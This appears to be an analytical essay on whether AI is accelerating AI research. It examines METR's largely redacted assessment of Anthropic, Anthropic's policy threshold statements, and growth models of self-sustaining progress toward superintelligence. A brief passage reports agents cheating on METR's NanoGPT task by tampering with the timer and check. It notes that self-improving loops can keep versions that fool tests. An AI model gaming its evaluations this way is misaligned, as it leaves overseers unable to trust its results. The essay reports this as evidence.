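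AI companies may also be keeping improvements to their training methods secret. METR notes that Anthropic limited how much Fable 5 would help with developing frontier language models. Public records and tests by outsiders could therefore understate what the companies achieve with their own models.

### Slow feedback and gamed scores

Most of the successes came on tasks where attempts could be tested quickly and with few resources. In March 2026, according to Cunningham and Shetty, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to the code for training a small language model. About 20 of the changes helped, together cutting training time by around 11 percent. Each trial took about five minutes, so the search took two days. If each had taken a week, 700 trials in a row would have taken more than 13 years.

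Some real AI research is that slow. METR notes that it may take millions of dollars' worth of computing to find out whether a new training algorithm works on a leading model. Researchers try ideas on small models first, but what works there may fail at full scale, as the agents' method did at Anthropic. But some ideas carry over. Muon, a training algorithm from the NanoGPT contest, was later used to train much larger models such as Kimi K2.

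Scores are also easier to game than to improve honestly. In early versions of METR's NanoGPT task, agents tried to cheat, so METR moved the timer and the final check into files the agents couldn't edit. Cheating is a bigger problem in a loop like the Darwin Gödel Machine's than in a single test, because the loop keeps and builds on a version that scores well by fooling the test.

People also chose the problem in all these tests, so even a perfect score would not show that an agent can tell which problems are worth solving. This matters less when agents work with researchers, who can pick the question, spot dead ends and throw out inflated results. METR expects such teams to do better than either people or AI alone if people use AI sensibly, but says this would be difficult to test in an experiment. Tests of agents working alone could therefore underestimate how much AI contributes to AI research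 today.

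## Observations from inside AI companies

AI companies can observe researchers and AI systems working together, often on secret models and methods. Outside tests leave this out. The companies can also choose what to publish. Anthropic is the best-documented case, because in 2026 it gave METR access to its internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is now improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the acceleration is probably due to AI. But Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published version, so readers can't check much of the assessment themselves.

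### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

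METR also saw results for models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. Public scores lag behind a company's progress for as long as it holds a model back, so these three models are the best evidence of the current pace.

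The assessment team hadn't expected to find much acceleration. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the assessment, explains why: improvements get harder to find and progress depends heavily on growing compute, so a large acceleration would probably need a remarkable increase in some other input. Most of the project's staff now think that Anthropic improves its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They still disagree, and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The team's initial scepticism counts in favour of the conclusion, although readers can't see most of what changed their minds.

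### The bend in the benchmark scores

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The index's arbitrary scale doesn't affect the ratio of two growth rates, but comparing them depends on a point representing the same amount of progress at high scores as at low ones. If points became easier to gain as scores rose, steady progress would look like acceleration.

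The estimate also depends on how METR analyses the scores. Bot Mutiny reports that the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied the statistical method, the benchmarks and the models included. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that almost every version still gave a figure of around two. The low values are therefore exceptions, but they show that the confidence interval understates the uncertainty.

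The philosopher Toby Ord offered what Rodriguez considers the strongest objection. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for this jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. In the example above, 5 of the year's 19 points would come from the jump, and the other 14 would be the new underlying rate.

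Later models can help tell a jump from a steeper trend, because after a jump the scores should resume rising at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that these unreleased models also explain why METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model.

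However, three models that finished training within about four months are weak evidence of a trend. In McNerney and colleagues' simulations, a technology held back by one bottleneck improved in sudden steps even though the underlying search for improvements stayed the same. A few good months at one company could have a similar cause.

A new training method can also speed up progress, even if AI does no more of the research than before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress across developers sped up on three of four measures, and that two separate straight lines fit the scores best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long series of written steps before they answer, and one for other models. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. METR's comparison period includes the industry's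 switch to reasoning models, so the switch may explain part of the difference between the two periods.

### Anthropic's past or its rivals' past

The ratio of 1.9 compares Anthropic with its own past. When METR includes models from all developers, the ratio falls to 1.4. If, hypothetically, Anthropic's scores used to rise by 10 points a year and the industry's best by 14, a rise of 19 points a year now would be 1.9 times Anthropic's earlier rate but only about 1.4 times the industry's earlier rate.

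Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for this gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case its earlier progress was faster than it looked and 1.9 is too high. Or rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case their scores rose faster than their models' real abilities and 1.4 is too low. Rodriguez adds that Anthropic may have been catching up, which is easier than leading because others have already shown what works.

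Outsiders can test some of this with public data. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli did so expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it. The interpretation still depends on whether the factor is 1.4 or 1.9. At 1.4, ordinary changes in training methods might account for much of the acceleration, but 1.9 is harder to explain without some large new input.

Tuning to benchmarks at Anthropic would exaggerate the acceleration only if the tuning had increased since October 2025, because a constant amount would affect both periods equally. An increase is quite possible, because AI agents do best on problems whose answers a computer can check, and these are also the easiest to turn into training exercises. METR's text in the uncutnews.ch translation lists the index's focus on checkable tasks as one reason its estimate may be too high. Some of the gain could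 be the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which the skills useful for AI research improve faster than the rest.

METR also gives reasons why its estimate may be too low. Some growth rates appear to have risen further in recent months, and the index has at times understated the growth in models' practical abilities. Rodriguez mentions mathematics, where benchmark scores haven't started rising much faster even though AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems.

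### Why METR credits AI

Anthropic's growing training compute is enough to explain why its models keep improving, but it could explain why they are improving faster than before only if compute were also growing faster. METR had figures for the compute used in each area of training and is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration.

That conclusion covers only the compute used to train models. It doesn't rule out a sudden increase in compute for experiments, which could also speed up progress without any help from AI.

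METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. According to Rodriguez's summary of the public reasoning, new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but they don't explain why it has lasted. The acceleration also began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours.

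In the interviews, one researcher told METR that teams had found very promising directions only because people could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked. Staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and that fully autonomous work contributes little, although there were signs that this would soon change.

If Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it used to, and AI's growing contribution accounts for 80 percent of the increase, that contribution adds about 0.7 times the old pace. Without it, the company would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

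It is hard to do more than judge how much AI assistance sped up Anthropic's research, because no comparable company had the same ideas and computers without it. Anthropic's staff, training methods and tools also all changed during the same year. Nobody assigned AI at random, as METR did in its trials, so the tasks and teams that used it most may be the ones that would have progressed fastest anyway. The timing fits METR's explanation, but a single change of pace at one company would also fit several others.

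METR also looked for bottlenecks that could stop further progress in the next twelve months, in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments. It found no significant ones, but it isn't confident of this, because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### What the redactions hide

METR's access terms let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the published text. METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing information. METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic says the redactions targeted "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

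*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that the missing parts include the reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers can therefore dispute METR's account of the slope of the benchmark scores, but they have very little information for judging the 80 percent figure.

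The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic had redacted, and that the scores were only the part left unredacted. If so, a flaw in the scores weakens the conclusion less than it seems to, but outsiders can't check the stronger evidence for flaws.

Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the matter, because much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

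Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on the day of publication. In the text, printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agrees with many of METR's conclusions and writes that AI is speeding up the company's research, though it is hard to say exactly how much. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details of what drives the acceleration are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks METR worries about. Both reasons are plausible, but the first would lead a company to withhold the same information even if it had no safety concerns.

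METR's independence also has limits. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, a report by the Associated Press, explains that METR is funded by donations and accepts no pay for its evaluations, but that AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Because METR needs the companies to keep working with it, it has some reason to soften its criticism. In this case, it published a criticism of Anthropic's risk report on the same day, which suggests that it wasn't holding back much.

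### Anthropic's own measurements

Anthropic publishes several figures of its own on how much AI contributes to its work. They have all risen steeply.

| Measure | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | low single digits (before February 2025) | more than 80 percent (May 2026) |
| Code merged per contributor, compared with 2021–2024 | 2.5 times (late 2025) | 8 times (spring 2026) |
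| Share of AI research and development work that Claude leads | under 1 percent (February 2026) | 26 percent (August 2026) |
| Staff estimates of their own uplift | 4 times (March 2026, median) | about 12 times (October 2026, average) |

None of these figures measures how fast the models improve. Claude's share of the code would be 80 percent whether total output had grown eightfold or not at all. That share also can't rise much further, so it will soon be no use for measuring further gains.

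The share of work that Claude leads, meaning work it carries out under human supervision, is a closer measure of how much of the research people still do. Anthropic had its own models rate the work, so the figure depends on AI's judgement of AI. A quarter of the work may also include less than a quarter of the important decisions. According to McCandlish's summary, METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

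The staff polls are the least reliable. The October figure comes from informal polls on Slack and is about double what staff reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI sped up or slowed down their work.

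The polls also summarise the answers in different ways. If five people put their uplift at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 46, the median is 4 and the average is 12. According to a commentator quoted by wunan in *wunan's Shortform*, heavy users of an earlier Anthropic model reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean of more than 3 in its system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. A few people who gave very high answers may therefore account for part of the increase from 4 to 12, although the doubling since Mythos 5 compares two similar polls.

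### What eight times as much code is worth

The volume of code is at least a count of something people did. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work out what an eightfold increase in code implies about research. He presents the result as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI speeds up nothing else. Kwa's simplest model raises the growth in code output to the power of code's former share of working time, which gives a researcher uplift of

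8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

A more general model allows for how easily code can replace other work, such as planning experiments or interpreting results. If extra code is nearly useless without more of the other work, researchers will move their time away from coding, and coding must have become extremely fast for the volume to rise eightfold anyway. If code can replace other work, they will spend more time on it, so a smaller gain in speed is enough. The two effects nearly cancel:

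| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent on code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5 percent | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17 percent | 2.8 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50 percent | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83 percent | 2.9 |

Kwa thinks it implausible that Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5 percent of their time on code, and concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5. This conflicts with the estimate of 0.25 by Demirer and colleagues for software on GitHub. With a value that low, Kwa's formulas would require coding to be about 270 times as fast as before. The conflict may arise because AI research is less prone to bottlenecks than the steps from writing code to releasing software, or because much of Anthropic's extra code is worth less than the old code, in which case the eightfold figure overstates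 useful output.

Kwa considers that AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers' finished changes were somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. A middle value of 1.83 would cut the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. Kwa also allows for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code. This correction alone gives an uplift between 2.3 and 2.7, and both corrections together give 1.8 to 2.1.

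He doubts that wordiness explains most of the growth. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began.

People may also produce code of little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a viewer for the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one check. Some people may write more code because AI makes it fun. Kwa's model assumes that researchers divide their time to advance their research as much as possible, so it would treat such code as valuable. One reader of Kwa's post described a similar pattern in product development, where AI let people test more ideas but they found good ones about as often as before.

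However, the calculation assumes that AI speeds up only coding. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa settles on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. That is a sensible guess for the spring of 2026, but wordy code and code of little value could together bring it below 2.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Research needs compute as well as labour, so an uplift of 2.5 for researchers would alone make a company's models improve less than 2.5 times as fast. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI risk researcher, in which the speed of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.8 speeds up research by a factor of 1.8, and doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of about 3.5.

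Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, arrives at a much higher requirement. She works backwards from a doubling in the pace at which the models improve:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If growth in compute doesn't speed up, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. (These figures correspond to compute supplying between a third and a half of the earlier progress.)
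2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, researchers' labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up. Cotra uses a speed-up of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty, which means 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months, the required uplift may be about 10.

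Much of the gap between 3.5 and 10 arises because Kwa and Cotra define a doubling differently. Kwa asks when research would go twice as fast, while Cotra asks when the models would improve twice as fast. Part of that improvement comes from training compute, which better research assistance doesn't increase. Cotra's third step is the fading of one-off gains in the Jones equation.

Cotra says her figure of 10 agrees surprisingly well with the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is weak evidence, since she calls her number very uncertain and METR gives the polls hardly any weight.

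Starting from Kwa's estimate, her first two steps imply that an uplift of 2.5 would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.6 and the improvement of the models by only 30 to 40 percent. A doubling by October would mean that AI has become far more helpful within a few months, that it helps greatly with work other than coding, or that something besides AI is responsible for more of the acceleration than METR believes. The first explanation is credible because Model 2 and its successors are better than the models behind the spring figures, but it rests mainly on evidence that Anthropic has redacted.

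### Anthropic's changing verdict on a doubling

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes the version in force since July 2026, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in how fast its models improve, compared with the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI's part in the research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. By that point, Rodriguez explains, Anthropic plans to have made its AI much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

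Anthropic's published statements moved towards that threshold over the course of 2026:

| Date | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|
| April | The acceleration is "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI (system card of Claude Mythos Preview) |
| August | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (public risk report) |
| September | Progress is at least 1.5 times as fast (system card of Claude Opus 5.5) |
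| By early November | Progress is 1.7 times as fast (system card of Claude Haiku 5.5) |
| 2 November | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold (filing for its stock-market listing) |
| 10 November | The company treats the threshold as met (updated filing) |

In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but judged that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish it. Part of this evidence was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, in which Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on unpublished evidence.

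The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report differed in emphasis. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate of the acceleration just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

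In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to KSL, METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was also misleading. No measurement in this field can distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, and a reader of the public version would not have guessed how close to 2 Anthropic thought the factor was. Outside review is most useful when a company has to weigh its own evidence on a question where a "yes" would bring burdensome obligations, as Anthropic did here.

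The policy's wording explains some of the later shifts. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, reports that the company told TechCrunch on 2 November that its current models hadn't crossed the threshold. But the threshold also covers an acceleration the company only expects. Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* describes the change of 10 November as a reassessment of the risks from future models, not necessarily the result of a new technical discovery. Rodriguez reports that the updated filing is based on both the current pace and what Anthropic expects from its next models.

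The threshold's baseline is also stricter than METR's. METR compared the past year with the average pace between March 2024 and October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. For example, if the average was 10 points a year but the fastest sustained pace was 12, a current pace of 19 would be 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the fastest pace. Cotra interprets METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but that holds only if no earlier sustained pace was faster than the average, or if the next models speed up progress further.

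In his 5 November reply, McCandlish promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing, including where it stood against the policy.

### OpenAI's task measurements

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, which is unlikely to be typical. McCandlish wrote that the company started the process because it expected progress to keep accelerating, so METR was studying a company that already thought progress was accelerating. Most public information about other companies comes from the companies themselves.

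In September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. People still set the research priorities, and they had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed.

OpenAI reported in November that its AI's success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, with wide differences between kinds of work.

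The value of such a gain depends on how much time failures waste. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and setting up the agent and checking its result takes half an hour. If the agent succeeds 23 percent of the time and the researcher has to redo the failures, the average task takes 2.8 hours, a saving of 6 percent. At 46 percent it takes 2.1 hours, a saving of 29 percent. Doubling the success rate makes the saving almost five times as large because setup and checking take half an hour either way. On work where the agent still succeeds less than one time in six, the researcher would be faster without it.

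OpenAI's figures measure success on individual tasks, while METR's measure how fast a whole series of models improves, so OpenAI's figures can't establish that it has sped up as much as Anthropic. They do show that AI was quickly becoming more useful for research at a second company over the same months. OpenAI says it aims to have an AI researcher that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment" by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

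## Calibrated estimates: whether AI's feedback is strong enough to sustain itself

A company that improves its AI models twice as fast as before could still slow down if it stopped adding staff and computers. To judge whether AI's help alone would keep progress accelerating, researchers calibrate a growth model by replacing its symbols with measured values. The answer can be wrong because a value is wrong or because the model leaves something out, and better data can fix only the first problem.

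Cunningham and colleagues reduce the condition for self-sustaining acceleration to three factors:

returns to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

The product, or *feedback ratio*, is the same as Burtsev's. None of the three factors is easy to measure, and the second is the hardest.

### Returns to research in software

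Returns to research measure how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast research effort grows. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) surveyed ways of estimating such relationships in *Estimating idea production*. Cunningham and colleagues cite their work for the finding that past software discoveries alone don't make progress accelerate, so any acceleration also requires another feedback loop.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared the two growth rates for AI in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected estimates of how long algorithms take to double in efficiency. The estimates were 15 or 16 months for image recognition and 4 to 6 months for translation. For training language models, Epoch AI estimated 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 14. An informal analysis found that the cost of running a language model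 of fixed ability halved every 3.6 months, though cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins accounted for part of the drop. Eth and Davidson chose six months, a figure between the last two estimates, for both training and running.

They concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than the number of researchers, which puts returns above 1. The table shows how much the estimate of returns depends on the inputs. It combines Epoch AI's range and the six-month compromise with research effort that doubles or triples each year, roughly as fast as staff numbers have recently grown at the leading laboratories.

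| Time for efficiency to double | Returns if effort doubles every year | Returns if effort triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 5 months | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Five of the eight combinations are above 1, so the conclusion is reasonable but far from secure. Counting only people as research effort probably overstates the returns, because some of the progress came from laboratories buying far more computing power for experiments. Counting only efficiency as progress probably understates them, because software has also given AI systems entirely new abilities, which Eth and Davidson think may matter more than doing old tasks with less compute.

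Their conclusion also assumes that AI has replaced every researcher. Today's AI does only part of the research, so returns above 1 don't show that progress would sustain itself now.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

Even a laboratory with unlimited AI researchers has to test their ideas on a limited number of computers. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute for experiments. In the table, the two are equally important at the start and compute stays fixed.

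| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 10 times the researchers | With 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from changes in their relative prices. If companies buy much more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper, the two are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu found that they were good substitutes in one version of their model but complements in the other, which means that a shortage of one limits the use of the other.

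The versions give different results because they count experiments differently. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to wages, and a laboratory responds by buying four times as much of it per researcher. That implies an elasticity of 2. But suppose the largest training runs have also grown eightfold, and an idea has to be tested at that scale. A full-sized experiment then costs four times as much relative to wages, and the laboratory can afford only half as many per researcher, so the same purchases imply an elasticity of 0.5.

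The data can't settle the question until someone finds out how large an experiment has to be, which is why Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The required size probably differs between kinds of research, since a small run can show that a faster way of loading data works but may not show whether a new training algorithm does.

Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same hardware could run more experiments. That would ease the compute bottleneck, but it wouldn't help with ideas that only a full-sized run can test, unless those algorithms also let a smaller run reach the same capability.

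### Gains that depend on scale

*On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly algorithmic efficiency improves in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of general data. It puts progress at about 1.5-fold a year in small runs and 2.5-fold a year in the largest. Over six years, those rates would compound to 11-fold and 244-fold gains, respectively. These estimates conflict with the usual models, which treat algorithmic efficiency as a single number, as if a better method saved the same percentage of compute in every training run.

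If compute stopped growing, a laboratory would lose whatever part of the gain comes from moving to larger runs. With research effort tripling every year, progress of 2.5-fold a year corresponds to returns of 0.83, and progress of 1.5-fold a year corresponds to returns of only 0.37. The estimate of 0.37 is probably too low for a laboratory that had fixed compute and looked for methods that suit small runs.

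This matters a great deal for any test of whether acceleration can sustain itself, because all the measurements come from a period when compute was growing several-fold a year.

### The calculation of September 2026

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues put rough values into the condition. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort were both tripling every year, which gives a value of 1 for the returns to research.

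To estimate how capability responds, they compared models' Epoch Capabilities Index scores with their training compute. The slope is about 6.5, so tripling the compute adds about 7 points (6.5 × ln 3). They assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount. Gundlach and colleagues' result counts against this assumption.

The remaining factor is how much research effort one more ECI point adds. With the other two fixed, the threshold is

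1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

For AI's feedback to sustain itself, each ECI point would have to add about 15 percent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15 percent more productive.

They then estimated the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't established that AI sped up engineers at all. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff put their uplift at fourfold. If AI's help grew from nothing to fourfold over those 16 points, each point added

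ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percent. The feedback ratio is then 0.56. In a year, better algorithms would add 7 points and so raise research effort about 1.9-fold, when it would have to triple to keep progress from slowing.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback over this period was too weak to sustain itself but was getting stronger. They call the calculation very rough and say they have almost no direct evidence on research effort per point.

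### Which inputs reverse the result

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were in September.

| Change | Feedback ratio |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.56 |
| Algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year, as in small training runs | 0.21 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite | 1.18 |
| Research effort doubles every year instead of tripling | 0.89 |
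| Uplift is twofold, the highest median for gains in value in METR's survey | 0.28 |
| Uplift is twelvefold, as in Anthropic's October staff polls | 1.01 |
| The fourfold uplift applies to only half of research effort | 0.28 |
| The whole fourfold gain came with the last 8 of the 16 points | 1.13 |

Three of these changes push the ratio above 1. It reaches 1 with an uplift of about 12, with algorithms that improve about sevenfold a year, or with a fourfold gain within the last nine points. Smaller errors can together push it above 1 too. If research effort only doubled each year and the uplift was fivefold, the ratio would be 1.04.

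Timing matters most, because the 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI went from barely useful to writing most of Anthropic's code. Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to have a growing effect, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The fourfold uplift is very likely too high, as they acknowledge. Engineers' uplift also overstates the gain in research effort, which depends on experiments as well as labour.

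The model leaves out some feedback. Cheaper ways of running AI would let a laboratory run more AI researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues show in an appendix that this loop could push total feedback over the threshold. They think the loop is weak at present, because the agents in METR's NanoGPT test gained little from spending beyond the first few thousand dollars. The calculation also omits the loop through revenue and investment, and the chance that a shortage of data limits capability.

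### A loop several times too weak

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. That implies a feedback ratio between 0.1 and 0.2, far below the September figure, although Naam links to the same model.

A second method in Cunningham and colleagues' study can produce ratios this low. It treats AI as a workforce and weights it by the share of research spending that goes to running it. Older estimates imply that one ECI point has the same effect as about 15 to 30 percent more AI workers. If running AI takes a tenth of research spending, each point adds 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort, and the ratio is 0.1 to 0.2. To reach the threshold, running AI would have to take about half of research spending at the higher estimate and slightly more than all of it at the lower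 one.

The one-tenth share is an assumption, because no laboratory publishes the figure. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1 percent or less, but it could be substantial by now. The conversion from points to workers is also uncertain, because it combines two studies of different tasks and older models.

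Naam argues more broadly that improving AI meets diminishing returns at every step, and that full autonomy wouldn't remove them. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he extends this argument to large numbers of agents working in parallel. He finds that extra agents help to solve many problems faster but add little on harder ones, and that models of an intelligence explosion assume much larger gains. A million agents would work 1,000 times as fast as one if research speed rises with the number of agents to the power 0.5, but only about 4 times as fast if the power is 0.1.

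This is a serious challenge to Eth and Davidson, who expect automated researchers to outnumber the leading human ones by orders of magnitude. It is less of a challenge to the idea of a loop in which each new model is better at research than the last. Naam concedes that there is less experimental data than he would like.

He also argued in September that there were no signs of acceleration. That part of his case is weaker now, because METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before.

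### If the acceleration compounds

Cotra draws a far more dramatic conclusion from METR's finding. She reasons that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it may have multiplied researchers' labour about tenfold. She compares this to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth much more than replacing each researcher with a team of ten. Better models should then speed up researchers further, and those researchers should produce the next models sooner. If this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

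A simple example (not Cotra's own model) shows how a doubling could lead there. Suppose a laboratory now makes in six months the progress that used to take a year. If the next step of that size takes three months, the one after it six weeks, and so on, the total time never exceeds twelve months, however many steps there are. But if each step takes only 10 percent less time than the last, the first five take about two years. If each takes longer than the last, the acceleration has ended. A single measurement showing that the pace has doubled can't distinguish between these three cases.

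The halving could not continue forever, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that growth can be faster than exponential without heading towards infinity at a fixed date.

It is fair to call Cotra's extrapolation "naive". It depends on AI having caused most of the acceleration, which she has to take on trust because she didn't see the unredacted report. In estimating labour, she also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between researchers and experiments, so compute never sets a hard limit. Most importantly, each gain in capability must add enough help to outpace the rising difficulty of research, a condition that Cunningham and colleagues tried to test.

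### What the doubled pace changes

The most obvious update to the September calculation is to replace its uplift of 4 with the 12 from Anthropic's staff polls. That brings the ratio to the threshold, but only if the newer models still count as 16 points better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They are better than Opus 4.8, so the gain is spread over more points, which lowers the ratio. Cotra's own assumptions also give a lower ratio of 0.47 over 16 points, because a tenfold increase in labour with half the weight raises research effort only 3.2-fold.

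That figure is still an average. Suppose uplift rose from 2.5 in the spring, as Kwa estimates, to 10 in October. With labour at half the weight, the recent ratio would exceed 1 only if the models gained fewer than about 4.5 points over that period.

A doubled pace is also possible with a loop that can't sustain itself. If staff and computing keep growing as before, a constant feedback ratio F eventually multiplies the rate of algorithmic progress by

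1 / (1 − F)

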